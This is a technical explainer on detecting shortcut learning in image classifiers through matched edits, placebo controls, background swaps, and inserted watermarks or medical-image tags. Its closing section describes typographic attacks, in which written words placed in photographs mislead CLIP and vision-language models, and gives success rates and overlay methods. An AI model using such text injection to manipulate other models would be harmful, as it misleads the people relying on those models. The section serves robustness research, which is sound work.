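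A vision transformer can run without some of its patch tokens, so a removed region doesn't have to be filled in. The small transformer that Jain and colleagues tested kept its original predictions even when large parts of the image were missing. Retraining the ResNet on images with half of their patches blacked out also made its predictions less sensitive to missing regions. But the retrained network is a different classifier, so a test for shortcuts in the original cannot rely on it.

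The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) warns that replacing pixels with their average, or with any fixed value, does not necessarily remove information, because the shape of the filled area remains visible.

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, had to deal with this when they built cue-only tests. They were studying explanation-guided learning, a family of training methods that use marked object regions to steer a network toward the right evidence. Their images show a piece of clothing on a small photograph as background. The shortcut is a colored square in the corner, a type of background that usually accompanies the item, or a color cast over the whole picture. For testing, they split each image into two:

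- The object-only image keeps the clothing and replaces everything else with the average color of the dataset.
- The shortcut-only image keeps the colored square, the background or the color cast. Where the background is the shortcut, the average color also fills the region where the clothing was.

They summarize the result as the foreground preference, the accuracy on object-only images minus the accuracy on shortcut-only images:

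$$\Phi = A_{\text{FG}} - A_{\text{SC}}$$

In the shortcut-only images, the cue always matches the class, so a network that relied on it completely could reach 100%. An ordinary ResNet-18 did better on the colored square alone than on the clothing alone, even when the square had matched the class in only half of the training images. With backgrounds and color casts, it did better on the shortcut alone only when the correlation was strong. $\Phi$ is 0 both for a network that scores 90% on each kind of image and for one that scores 10% on each, so a report of $\Phi$ should include both accuracies.

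The background images are filled in where the object was cut out so that the hole doesn't reveal the object's shape. A network could recognize a shirt from a shirt-shaped hole, and researchers would wrongly attribute the result to the background. Filling the hole with the average color makes it less conspicuous, but its edge can still show if the filled area follows the clothing's outline exactly. Dembinsky and colleagues used a safer method in one of their training procedures, covering the object with a circle large enough to enclose it, so that every item left a hole of the same shape. The circle's size and position still reveal something about the object, though much less than the outline of a sleeve would, and the circle also hides some of the background.

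### Why the control needs the same operation

The black squares changed the ResNet's answers whatever they covered. If someone had blacked out a suspected tag and seen a flip, the tag might have had nothing to do with it. A placebo edit measures this side effect: it uses the same operation as the test but leaves the meaning of the suspected cue unchanged. If the test removes a tag by retouching a corner, the placebo retouches an equally large piece of plain grass. If the test replaces a meadow with asphalt, the placebo replaces it with another meadow, a control that the next section takes up. The effect to report is then the difference between the two changes on the same image:

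$$\Delta_i^{\text{test}} - \Delta_i^{\text{placebo}}$$

Goyal and colleagues used an early form of this check on a generative network that produced edited digits. They added a meaningless feature to a random half of the images, so that it could not help identify the digit, and measured an effect of 0.003. They also ran the opposite check by changing the digit itself, which has to matter, and measured an effect of 0.152 on a scale whose upper limit they put at about 0.2. An effect near zero there would have meant that the edits were too weak to reveal anything. They caution that an estimate can pass both checks and still be wrong, though failing either one suggests that it is badly wrong.

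A control edit that is milder than the test edit can produce false findings, as Alavi's experiments show. Alavi collects the images on which a network is most and least confident, changes a suspected cue, and checks whether the logit margin moves more than it does under two pixel controls, a slight change of brightness and a mild blur. In one run on photographs of land birds, replacing the background lowered the margin by 9.89. The blur lowered it by 2.99 and the brightness change by only 0.01, so almost any edit would have had a larger effect than the brightness control.

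Alavi then treated placebo edits as if they were suspected shortcuts. These edits replaced a background with another of the same type, moved a watermark, or swapped an accompanying object for a similar one. Ten of the 30 placebos counted as confirmed shortcuts when measured against the pixel controls, but none did when the controls included placebo edits. In a larger check that replaced each real edit with a second placebo, the pixel controls gave 14 false confirmations out of 64 and the placebo controls gave none.

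Much of the change in margin after a placebo edit, which swaps in another background of the same type, comes from the choice of images. A land bird that the network classifies with extreme confidence probably stands in front of an unusually typical forest. Almost any other forest will be less typical, so the swap lowers the margin. For the least confident images, the same kind of swap tends to raise it. Changing only brightness or blur keeps the original forest and so misses most of this effect. In one run on the bird photographs, changing the type of background lowered the margin by 8.65 on average and placebos lowered it by 1.87, so more than a fifth of the apparent effect would have occurred without a change of type.

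All 34 real edits that passed the first round of tests also passed the stricter comparison against placebo controls. But Alavi introduced this comparison only after seeing the results, and the shortcuts involved had large effects. Among the 128 comparisons in the larger check, about six should have fallen below the usual 5% significance level by chance, but none did, so the test is stricter than it needs to be and might miss a weak shortcut.

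Some edits have no good placebo. When the test adds a watermark to a clean photograph, there is no existing watermark to move, and Alavi's placebo left such images unchanged. The evidence for the watermark's effect therefore had to come from images that already had one, by comparing removing it with moving it. Moving it is a fair placebo only if position doesn't matter to the classifier. The Fisher vector model had separate weights for the bottom left quarter of the image, so moving the copyright tag to another corner could have lowered the horse score almost as much as deleting it. Deleting the tag would then have seemed to have little effect compared with the placebo, and the test could have missed the shortcut.

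## Replacing the context around an object

Testing whether a classifier relies on the meadow around a horse requires a picture of the same horse somewhere else. Few such pictures exist, so researchers cut the horse out of its photograph and paste it into another. *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) used this method on thousands of ImageNet photographs to build a benchmark called ImageNet-9. The networks it tested are old, but researchers still use the benchmark, and its design separates the effect of a new background from the effect of pasting.

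### Cutting, filling and pasting

The first step is to make a mask, which marks the pixels that belong to the object. The photograph that supplies the new background usually has an object of its own, so the second step is to remove that object and fill the hole. The third step combines the two pictures:

$$x' = A \odot F + (1 - A) \odot B$$

Here $F$ is the photograph with the horse, $B$ is the filled background, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The mask $A$ is 1 on the horse, 0 outside it, and between 0 and 1 along the outline, where it blends the two pictures to soften the cut edge.

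Xiao and colleagues started from boxes that ImageNet's annotators had drawn around objects. They used GrabCut, an older algorithm that separates an object from its surroundings largely by color, to find the outline inside each box. To fill the hole left by removing an object, they tiled the largest strip of the photograph outside the box. They avoided neural networks for this step because a network might have learned to fill a gap in a flower with an insect. They also checked the test images by hand and removed those where the cut-out included much of the old background or where a second dog remained outside the box.

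Newer software can do much of this checking. For the dog pictures in the *Spawrious* benchmark, *Inference Dynamics* had two segmentation models outline each dog and kept a picture only if the outlines overlapped by more than 80%. A generative model then made three attempts at removing the dog from the background photograph, and the procedure selected the version in which a detector found the least sign of an animal. If that version still looked too much like it contained an animal, the procedure discarded the background.

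### Eight versions of each photograph

ImageNet-9 has nine broad classes: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. Each class has 5,045 training images and 450 test images. The benchmark includes the original photographs and seven edited versions of them.

| Version | Object | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Original | unchanged | unchanged |
| Only-BG-B | black box | unchanged |
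| Only-BG-T | box filled with tiled background | unchanged |
| No-FG | black silhouette | unchanged |
| Only-FG | unchanged | black |
| Mixed-Same | unchanged | from a photograph of the same class |
| Mixed-Rand | unchanged | from a photograph of a random class |
| Mixed-Next | unchanged | from a photograph of the next class in the list |

Every way of filling the space left by a removed object leaves some information about it. A black box hides the animal but shows roughly how large it was. To measure this leak, Xiao and colleagues tested a network trained only on objects against black backgrounds on pictures with the objects removed. It scored 24% with black boxes and 23% with tiled ones, compared with 11% for guessing. Tiling therefore did little to hide the size of the box.

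A black silhouette also preserves the object's shape. A network trained on a larger collection of photographs from the nine classes scored 56% with silhouettes and 34% with black boxes. Shape may not explain the whole difference, since a silhouette also shows the background between the object's outline and the edge of its box. A network trained on the smaller standard set scored 42% and 33%. This nine-point difference is too large to be chance with 4,050 test images, although Xiao and colleagues describe the two scores as similar and conclude that this network did not use shape effectively.

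Filling the surroundings with another photograph avoids a blank area, but it can leave rough edges and a thin rim of the old background around the object. It also adds evidence for another class. The network trained on the larger collection recognized 84% of objects against black and 76% against random backgrounds, so removing the context did less harm than replacing it with a misleading one.

### Why the control is another background of the same class

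Mixed-Same is the placebo edit for Mixed-Rand. It puts a dog on a background from another dog photograph, with the same cutting and pasting. The background gap is the difference in accuracy between the two versions:

$$G = A_{\text{same}} - A_{\text{rand}}$$

The results for four versions of the same network, a ResNet-50, show how much the control matters:

| Training images | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Gap |
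|---|---|---|---|---|
| all of ImageNet | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 |
| nine classes, larger set | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 |
| nine classes, standard set | 86.0% | 73.8% | 53.6% | 20.2 |
| nine classes, Mixed-Rand versions | 73.2% | 71.3% | 71.5% | −0.2 |

The first two networks both lose about 20 points between the original photographs and random backgrounds, but the control shows that they depend on the background's class to different degrees. The network trained on all of ImageNet loses 14 of those points even when the new background comes from the right class, so only the other 6 depend on the background's class. For the network trained on the larger nine-class set, 14 points do. The loss that depended on the background's class ranged from 6 to 14 points across the five ImageNet-trained networks that Xiao and colleagues tested, and from 13 to 22 across the five trained on the larger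 nine-class set.

Same-class backgrounds are an imperfect control. The class "bird" covers 52 kinds of bird, so a duck may end up in a forest, and some of the drop in accuracy under Mixed-Same could be a real effect of context. A background from a random class can also come from the object's own class. Both problems make the gap smaller than the full effect of the background.

A smaller gap also doesn't necessarily mean that a network handles strange backgrounds better. The first two networks in the table were about equally accurate on random backgrounds, but the ImageNet-trained one had a smaller gap because it gained less from a matching background. Xiao and colleagues tested two possible reasons for the difference between the two kinds of training but left the question open. Training a network to distinguish 144 classes instead of nine reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, and using more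 images of the same classes did not noticeably reduce it.

Training on random backgrounds removed the gap, but the resulting network scored 73% on ordinary photographs, 13 points lower than the network trained on the original images. Some of this drop may come from the lack of unedited photographs in training, and some from the loss of useful context.

### The worst background, and images that need theirs

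Xiao and colleagues also looked for the most damaging background for each object. For 87.5% of the objects, they found at least one background that made the network predict the background's class. One insect background made the network classify 52% of the non-insect objects as insects.

The 87.5% figure is the share of objects defeated by at least one of many backgrounds, so it grows with the number of backgrounds tried and is not an error rate. If each background had a 1% chance of defeating a given object, independently of the others, about 207 tries would defeat 87.5% of objects. An object also counts if the network mistakes it for an insect no matter which background it is pasted onto, because insect backgrounds are among those tried. The result shows that someone who searches for harmful combinations can easily find them, but the background gap is a better guide to the average effect.

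To find the images whose classification depended on the background, Xiao and colleagues compared the network's predictions on three versions of each image: the original, the object on a random background, and the tiled background without the object.

| Category | Original | Random background | Background alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background required | right | wrong | right |
| Background and object required | right | wrong | wrong |
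| Background fools | wrong | right | wrong |
| Background and object fool | wrong | right | right |
| Background irrelevant | same result as on random background | same result as on original | either |

The first two categories together made up about 35% of the images for the network trained on the standard set. The "background fools" category made up 3%, so in ordinary photographs the background helped this network much more often than it hurt.

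However, the 35% is not corrected for the placebo. It counts every image that the network got right in the original and wrong on a random background, including images where the pasting itself caused the error. The network's accuracy was 86% on the originals, 74% on same-class backgrounds and 54% on random ones, so 12 of the 32 points were lost even when the new background came from the same class. The 35% also comes from a network trained on relatively little data, and the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 lost only 20 points in total.

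### How a better network can use backgrounds more and be misled less

Among the ImageNet-trained networks, those with higher accuracy on ordinary photographs generally also had higher accuracy on backgrounds alone and a smaller background gap. The least accurate network, a small MobileNet, scored 15.7% on tiled backgrounds and had a gap of 13.6 points. The most accurate scored 20.6% and had a gap of 7.8 points.

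These trends are compatible because a network can get better at using both the background and the object. Suppose that in a weak network the object adds 1 to the logit margin of the correct class, while the background adds 1.5 if it matches the object and subtracts 1.5 if it conflicts. With a conflicting background the margin is −0.5, so the answer is wrong. In a better network the object might add 4 and the background might add or subtract 2. The background has a larger effect in this network, but the margin with a conflicting background is 2, so the answer is right.

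Accuracy on backgrounds alone is therefore a poor substitute for the gap, the drop in accuracy when the background no longer matches the object. EfficientNet-B0, a network from the same period, scored 11.9% on backgrounds alone, barely above guessing, yet its gap was also 11.9 points. It may have used the background only when an object was present, or the tiled pictures may have lowered its score on backgrounds alone. The trend toward smaller gaps in networks with higher ImageNet accuracy also has exceptions. The ResNet-50 had a smaller gap than a wider version that was more accurate on ImageNet.

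### Covering the diagnostic region

In medicine, the reverse test covers the region that shows the disease and leaves everything else visible. Suppose a network detects pneumonia in chest X-rays with an area under the ROC curve of 0.90, and still reaches 0.80 when a black rectangle covers both lungs. Since chance is 0.5, something outside the lungs must predict the diagnosis. It could be the metal token that identifies the hospital, or a breathing tube, a sign that the patient is already seriously ill.

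The meaning of such a result depends on whether the network was trained on the covered scans. If it was, a high score shows that the scans contain usable information outside the lungs, but not whether a network trained on whole scans uses that information. In ImageNet-9, for example, a network trained only on tiled backgrounds scored 50% on new pictures of that kind, while the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 scored 18% on the same pictures.

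The shape of the cover can also leak information about the object it hides. Dermatologists treat an irregular border as a warning sign of melanoma, and a black silhouette of a skin lesion preserves that border exactly. In ImageNet-9, networks trained and tested on silhouettes reached 71% accuracy, compared with 54% for black boxes. Using a rectangle of the same size and position for every patient avoids this leak, as long as it covers the whole lesion.

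Even with a good cover, a high score does not show that the network ignores the lungs when they are visible. It may use the token only when the lungs are hidden. Keeping the lungs visible and changing what surrounds them directly tests whether the network still relies on the surroundings then.

### Automated swapping and newer models

The same edits can serve as training data. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) automated all three steps. Much of the testing used Waterbirds, a benchmark of land birds and waterbirds pasted onto photographs of land or water. In the benchmark's training set, 95% of the birds of each kind are on the matching background.

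The researchers labeled 287 of the 4,795 training images by hand, marking which squares of a coarse grid contained the bird, and trained a small network to label the rest. A generative network filled the holes left by the removed birds, and the program pasted birds onto randomly chosen backgrounds at varying sizes, positions and angles. The researchers measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background the classifier handles worst. When the training set had no mismatched combinations, an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 33% and one trained with automated background swapping scored 92%.

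The quality of the filling made little difference. Replacing the generative network with the average color of each image lowered worst-group accuracy by only about two points. In training, every kind of bird appears on every kind of background, so learning to use a leftover patch would not help the network predict the label. This reasoning does not apply to tests of an existing classifier, which can respond to the filling, as the ResNet-50 did to black squares.

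Errors in the mask mattered more. A mask that included some background around the bird did little harm, but one that missed parts of the bird lowered accuracy considerably, probably because pieces of waterbirds stayed in the "empty" lake photographs and ended up next to land birds. In a test, the same mistake would make the background appear to predict the class better than it does.

Roder and Schweighofer also tested three general-purpose models without training them on the benchmarks: CLIP (2021), the segmentation model SAM 3 (2025), and Qwen3-VL-Thinking (2025), a language model that accepts images.

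| Model | Waterbirds, all images | Waterbirds, worst group | *Spawrious*, worst group in six settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 60.0% | 31.5% | 79.6–92.4% |
| SAM 3 | 64.1% | 38.0% | 51.2–64.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-Thinking | 86.5% | 70.6% | 72.8–85.7% |

The low scores on Waterbirds are only weak evidence that these models rely on backgrounds. CLIP got 60% right overall, where guessing would give about 50%, so it may just have been bad at telling land birds from waterbirds. It did much better on *Spawrious*, where the task is to name dog breeds. Measuring the background gap would settle the question, but that requires comparing the models' answers for the same bird on both kinds of background, which worst-group accuracy does not do.

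Qwen3-VL-Thinking was instructed to ignore the background, and its performance dropped significantly without that instruction. This suggests that the model uses the background by default, but less so when told to ignore it. These figures don't show whether the same is true of the stronger models released in 2026.

### Swapping the context inside the network

A matched pair can also show where in a network the background has its effect. *Inference Dynamics*, a 2026 preprint, ran a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on both pictures of each pair and stored the internal values at every layer. It then repeated the run on the original picture, but at one layer replaced the values at the background's location with those from the other picture. Let $z(x^1)$ be the logit for the original, $z(x^0)$ the logit with the new background, and $z_l$ the logit after a swap at layer $l$. The share of the background's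 effect that the swap undoes is

$$W_l = \frac{z(x^1) - z_l}{z(x^1) - z(x^0)}$$

If the logit is 5 for the original image and 2 with the new background, a swap that lowers it to 2.3 has $W_l = 0.9$, and one that lowers it only to 4.7 has $W_l = 0.1$.

Early swaps undid most of the effect, while late swaps undid very little. The pairs came from Waterbirds and from UrbanCars, a benchmark with two shortcuts. In 86% to 93% of them, $W_l$ fell to 0.2 or below and stayed there for at least three measured layers in a row, typically starting around 60% of the way through the network. The preprint, subtitled "Image Classifiers Keep Using Visual Cues After They Are Removed", calls this "evidence lock-in".

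The subtitle is misleading, because the swapped run starts from a picture that still contains the original background. By the late layers, the network has combined information from different parts of the picture, so values at the bird's location also depend on the water around it, and the swap does not change those values. If the swap replaced every value in a layer, the rest of the network would receive exactly what it receives from the other picture, and $W_l$ would be 1 at any depth. A low $W_l$ therefore means that information about the background has spread to locations that were not swapped.

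Some of the decline in the vision transformer follows from its design. Such a network normally computes its output from a separate class token, which has no location in the picture and which the experiment never replaced. Swapping the image tokens after the last layer cannot change the output, so $W_l$ has to be 0 there. The ResNet has no class token and averages the values from all locations just before the final weights, so after the last layer $W_l$ is exactly the share of the logit change that comes from the swapped locations.

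The preprint tested whether spreading explains the result. Its text defines lock-in more narrowly than its subtitle does, as a loss of control from the cue's original location. When the swap covered a wider area, lock-in began later but remained common, and the preprint concludes that the wider area over which late layers gather information is not enough to explain it. But even the widest swap in the ResNet left at least 10% of the locations untouched, and no swap included the transformer's class token. These controls therefore show that the information spreads beyond the neighborhood of the cue, but not that the network retains a cue in some other way.

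A placebo edit that replaced the background with another of the same type gives the measurements better support. It did not produce the same pattern, so the early effect of the swap depended on the kind of background.

The preprint also describes a small additional network trained to repair the values at the background's location. Repairs before lock-in worked better than later ones, as expected if the information is still mostly in one place. On ImageNet-9, the repair reduced the background gap from 14.1 to 7.7 points for the ResNet-50 and from 13.1 to 7.0 for the vision transformer. The repair needs a mask of the background for every new picture. On Waterbirds, a mask that missed 40% of the background lowered worst-group accuracy from 85% to 71%.

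## Adding and removing tags

A tag is easier to edit than a background because it isn't part of the photographed scene and usually covers only a small area. The formula for pasting an object onto a background works for a tag too:

$$x' = \alpha M \odot T + (1 - \alpha M) \odot x$$

Here $x$ is the photograph, $T$ is the tag, $M$ is 1 where the tag has ink and 0 elsewhere, and $\alpha$ is the opacity, from 0 (invisible) to 1 (solid). Pixels where $M$ is 0 do not change, so the two pictures in a matched pair have the same lighting and object outline.

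Removing a tag is less exact than adding one. A solid tag hides whatever was behind it, so the editor has to invent the missing pixels. Solving the formula for $x$ can in principle recover the pixels under a transparent tag. If a white stroke (brightness 255) at 40% opacity leaves a pixel at 162, the pixel underneath was $(162 - 102)/0.6 = 100$. This works only if the opacity is known and file compression hasn't altered the values, so the cleanest pairs start from an untagged photograph.

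### Which mark, where and how visible

The content, position, size and opacity of the tag determine which shortcuts the test can detect. Müller, Jacobs and colleagues (2022), in *Localized Shortcut Removal*, added dots to the training images of CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes. In one version the dot's color indicated the class, and in another its location did. On clean test images, a ResNet-18 scored 75.1% after ordinary training, 28.5% after training with the color dots and 41.9% with the location dots.

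They also trained a network to alter the images so that the classifier could no longer use the cue. It recolored the color dots and left them in place, but it painted over the location dots because recoloring them would not have hidden their location. Changing only a tag's color would therefore not have revealed the location shortcut.

Size and opacity involve a trade-off. A large, solid mark is easier for the classifier to detect, but it also hides more of the object, and then a wrong answer may have nothing to do with a shortcut. Three control edits help to separate these explanations:

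| Control edit | What it keeps | What an equally large effect suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The same strokes, scrambled | position, size, opacity | the wording does not matter |
| The same mark in another place | content, size, opacity | the position does not matter |
| A mark that accompanied no class in training | position, size, opacity | the classifier reacts to any such mark |

### The carton watermark in ImageNet

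*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) reports a tag that had gone unnoticed in ImageNet. Many training photographs of the class "carton" have a transparent watermark at the center, which gives the name of a carton factory or of a contact person at the factory in Chinese characters. The watermark doesn't appear on any of the carton photographs in the validation set, which researchers use for testing. A ResNet-50 recognized only 48% of those photographs, compared with 76% of images over all classes. Someone who didn't know about the watermark might have concluded that cartons are hard to recognize.

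To test for the shortcut, they overlaid a similar watermark on every validation image and called the result ImageNet-W. The table shows some of the models they tested. The last column is the change in the probability of "carton", averaged over images of all classes.

| Model | Accuracy without watermark | Change with watermark | Change on carton images | Change in carton probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
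| ResNet-50, ImageNet only | 76.1% | −26.7 | +40 | +7.56 |
| Vision transformer (ViT-L/16), ImageNet only | 79.6% | −6.2 | +34 | +0.82 |
| SWAG, fine-tuned (ViT-H/14), 3.6 billion images | 88.5% | −3.1 | +18 | +0.35 |
| CLIP (ViT-L/14), OpenAI's data | 76.5% | −4.4 | +12 | +0.01 |
| CLIP (ViT-H/14), LAION-2B | 77.9% | −3.6 | +16 | +0.03 |

Across all the models, accuracy fell by 10.7 points on average and accuracy on cartons rose by 26.7.

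The overall drop in accuracy is a poor measure of the shortcut because the watermark is at the center of the picture and covers part of most objects. CLIP lost about four points of accuracy while its average carton probability hardly changed, so nearly all of its new errors were probably predictions of classes other than carton. Even for the ResNet-50, the carton probability rose much less than accuracy fell.

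The carton images are better evidence. The watermark covers part of the carton, which should make it harder to recognize, yet every model recognized more cartons with the watermark than without it. But ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so CLIP's 12-point gain is a net gain of six pictures. That would be weak evidence from one model. All three CLIP models that Li and colleagues tested gained 12 to 16 points, but on the same 50 pictures.

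The watermark in ImageNet-W repeats the Chinese word for "shortcut" and does not name a factory. The models still responded to it, so Li and colleagues conclude that the models rely on the presence of a watermark, not its wording. Scrambling the strokes would test whether the watermark has to look like writing.

They also found watermarked cartons in LAION, a collection of captioned web images used to train some versions of CLIP. A larger training set doesn't remove a shortcut if the additional images come from the same web and have the same mark. (The title of their paper refers to what happens when researchers repair one shortcut and the classifier relies more on another.)

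### Symbols planted on chest X-rays

In *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features*, Palepu and Beam (2022) chose how strongly the symbols they added to chest X-rays predicted the patient's conditions, which nobody had done for the ImageNet watermark. They gave each of five conditions, such as fluid around the lungs, its own symbol. Each training X-ray had a 90% chance of getting symbols. If it did, there was a 90% chance that they matched the patient's conditions, and otherwise they matched the conditions the patient did not have. About 81% of the training images therefore had correct symbols, 9% had wrong ones and 10% had none.

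For each condition, they then made two versions of a test set of 234 X-rays. In one, the symbol was on every X-ray with the condition and on no others, so it agreed with the label. In the other, it was only on X-rays without the condition, so it contradicted the label.

They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random patient with the condition gets a higher score than a random patient without it. Suppose the rest of the image puts the sick patient ahead by $d$, which varies from pair to pair, and the symbol adds a fixed amount $\beta$ to a score. Then

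$$\text{AUC}_{\text{agree}} = P(d + \beta > 0) \qquad\qquad \text{AUC}_{\text{contradict}} = P(d - \beta > 0)$$

If the network ignores the symbol, $\beta$ is 0 and the two values are equal. If the symbol outweighs everything else, the first value is 1 and the second is 0. Between these extremes, the second value is the share of pairs in which the evidence from the patient's body is stronger than the symbol. The same kind of mark appears in both test sets, so any general disturbance from adding a mark would not by itself produce a large gap between the two values.

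| Network | No symbols | Symbol agrees | Symbol contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, trained without symbols | 0.866 | 0.866 | 0.865 |
| Ordinary, trained with symbols | 0.872 | 1.000 | 0.001 |
| The same, after more training on clean images | 0.814 | 0.992 | 0.012 |
| CLIP-style, trained with symbols | 0.686 | 0.946 | 0.165 |
| The same, after more training on clean images | 0.804 | 0.897 | 0.648 |

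The ordinary network trained with symbols did as well on clean X-rays as the one trained without them (0.872 and 0.866). A test on clean images would therefore not have revealed its reliance on the symbol, which it almost always followed when one was present. It had probably learned to classify X-rays by the lungs from the training images that had no symbol or the wrong one. Accuracy on clean images did collapse in Müller and colleagues' experiment, where the dots seem to have matched the class in every training image.

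More training on clean X-rays barely helped the ordinary network, which still scored 0.012 when the symbol contradicted the label. This makes sense because the symbols never appear in clean images, so the network's reliance on them causes no errors that training could correct.

The CLIP-style network learned to match X-rays to the radiologists' written reports. Palepu and Beam conclude that this made it less reliant on the symbols, and they suggest that detailed text ties image features to a symbol less closely than a yes-or-no label does. Before the extra training, though, this network also followed the symbol most of the time (0.165). It improved to 0.648 afterwards, but in that stage it was given a new final layer, trained only on clean images, while the ordinary network kept its old one. Some of the advantage may come from this difference rather than the reports. Giving the ordinary network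 a new final layer too would have separated the effect of the layer from that of the reports.

Palepu and Beam acknowledge that their symbols predicted the labels more strongly than marks in a typical collection would.

### Marks that entered medical images by accident

Technicians mark X-rays with a letter, usually R or L, to show which side of the patient is which. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups trained detectors on positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another, and the letters in the two sources differed in style. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained a detector this way on 408 positive X-rays from publications and websites and 112,120 negative X-rays from a single US hospital. Heatmaps often highlighted the letters, so the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative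 X-ray.

Adding the letter from the positive X-ray to the negative one raised the logit by 13.85, which multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million. On the positive X-ray, the logit fell by 5.63, which divided the odds by about 280.

As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size between the images. If $r$ of $n$ random swaps have a larger effect than the letter, the p-value is

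$$p = \frac{r+1}{n+1}$$

The p-value was 0.001 for the positive X-ray, so no random patch lowered the output as much as the letter did. It was 0.005 for the negative X-ray, so four of the 1,000 patches raised the output more than the letter did. Random patches are a strict control because some of them must have carried over lung tissue or other traces of the source. But all 1,000 came from the same two X-rays, so the p-values show only that the letter had an unusually large effect in this pair.

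In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection*, performance above chance dropped by about half on X-rays from other hospitals, but testing at new hospitals does not expose every shortcut. *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* describes another COVID-19 classifier, whose heatmap highlighted a letter R on the X-ray. It suggests several reasons why the letter might accompany the disease, including that newer machines may add it more often and that patients with COVID-19 often lie face down, which makes it more practical to put the letter on the detector plate. If the patients' position is the reason, the letter could predict the disease at other hospitals too, and the classifier would pass the test there while still relying on it. Swapping the letter would reveal that reliance at both the original hospital and a new one.

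Another accidental tag is the colored patch used for color calibration in photographs of skin lesions. In the ISIC collection, 46% of the benign lesions were photographed next to a patch, and none of the malignant ones were. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, trained a classifier on these photographs. They then removed the patches from benign test images, using a network that fills gaps with skin, and inserted patches into 361 malignant ones. They also trained another classifier on a copy of the collection with every patch replaced by skin.

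| Test images | Correct, original training | Correct, training without patches |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, with patch | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| The same, patch removed | 78.8% | 99.3% |
| Benign, never had a patch | 53.7% | 58.6% |
| Malignant | 88.6% | 83.9% |
| The same, patch inserted | 19.1% | 51.2% |

Accuracy on unedited benign photographs was 99.9% with a patch and 53.7% without one, a difference of 46 points. Removing the patch lowered accuracy by only 21 points, so comparing only unedited photographs would overstate the patch's effect. The rest of the difference must come from the photographs themselves, and Nauta and colleagues suggest that patches tend to appear next to lesions that are more clearly benign.

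Inserting a patch had a much larger effect. The share of malignant lesions that the classifier detected fell from 88.6% to 19.1%, so its answer changed from "malignant" to "benign" for 69.5% of all malignant lesions. The paper describes the 69.5% as a share of the lesions initially detected, but the correct figure for that group is 78%.

To check whether the inserted patches had just covered something important, Nauta and colleagues filled the same areas with skin instead, and the large drops did not occur. However, the classifier trained without patches, which had no opportunity to learn that patches mean "benign", also lost 33 points when patches were inserted. Nearly half of the 69.5-point drop might therefore be a reaction to an unfamiliar colored object next to the lesion. Alternatively, removing the patches may have left traces of color in the training images, since the outlines used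 to locate them did not always cover them completely and had to be enlarged. Inserting an object that accompanies neither diagnosis, such as a gray disc, would have helped measure the reaction to unfamiliar objects in general.

### Words written on objects

A copyright line or a colored patch predicts a class because of how someone collected the photographs, but a written word can also influence a model because the model can read it. CLIP learned from captioned images. To classify a picture, it turns the picture and each candidate label into a list of numbers and chooses the label whose list points in the direction most similar to the picture's. While working on *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021), OpenAI's researchers noticed that CLIP was using text in pictures to classify them. In some of their demonstrations, described in The Decoder's *openai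 discovers ai neuron previously known only from humans*, CLIP classified an apple with a handwritten note reading "iPod" as an iPod, a dog with the word "pizza" in the picture as a pizza, and a poodle covered in dollar signs as a piggy bank.

Researchers call these typographic attacks. Individual demonstrations don't show how often the attacks work. Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) measured this in *SCAM* with 1,162 photographs, each showing an object next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word, such as a clock next to a note that reads "taxi". They made two edited versions of each photograph, one with the writing covered in the note's color and one with the word put back in a computer font. The blank note is a good control because it removes only the writing.

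The models had to choose between the object and the written word, so guessing would give 50%.

| Model | Blank note | Handwritten word | Word in computer font |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-L/14-336), OpenAI | 99.2% | 33.9% | 26.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7B | 97.5% | 58.4% | 61.5% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% | 85.1% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 97.4% | 81.7% | 83.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.4% | 84.7% | 87.1% |
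| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% | 90.3% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% | 94.6% |

The handwritten word lowered accuracy by an average of 26 points across 99 models that, like CLIP, match images to labels. Larger notes lowered accuracy more. The other models in the table combine an image network with a language model and answer questions in words. They date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures may not apply to current models.

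Both LLaVA models process images with the CLIP network in the first row. CLIP alone matched two thirds of the pictures to the written word, but the larger LLaVA model named the object in 85%. CLIP must therefore pass on enough information to identify the object even when its own best match is the word. Westerhoff and colleagues credit the larger language model, which also did better on tests of reading text in images. A model can evidently get better at reading text and still be misled by it less often. Factors other than size also matter, since a 90-billion-parameter Llama model scored only 71%.

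The training data also mattered. Westerhoff and colleagues compared versions of one network trained on different selections of web images. The version trained on an unfiltered selection scored 88.7% with handwritten words. The score was 71.2% when the selection included only images that matched their captions well according to OpenAI's CLIP. This filter probably favors pictures that visibly contain the words of their captions, which would teach the new network to read too.

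Whether a digital overlay can replace a real note depends on the purpose, although Westerhoff and colleagues consider it a reliable substitute. Among the CLIP-like models that scored above 90% with blank notes, handwriting misled the average model on 359 pictures, and the overlay, which used a computer font, misled it on 495. The overlay worked on 95% of the pictures where handwriting did. It is therefore good for finding the pictures on which these models are vulnerable, but it overestimates how often handwriting would fool them, perhaps because the font is easier to read. For the models that answer in words, the overlay was slightly less effective than handwriting overall and worked on only 62% of the pictures where handwriting did.

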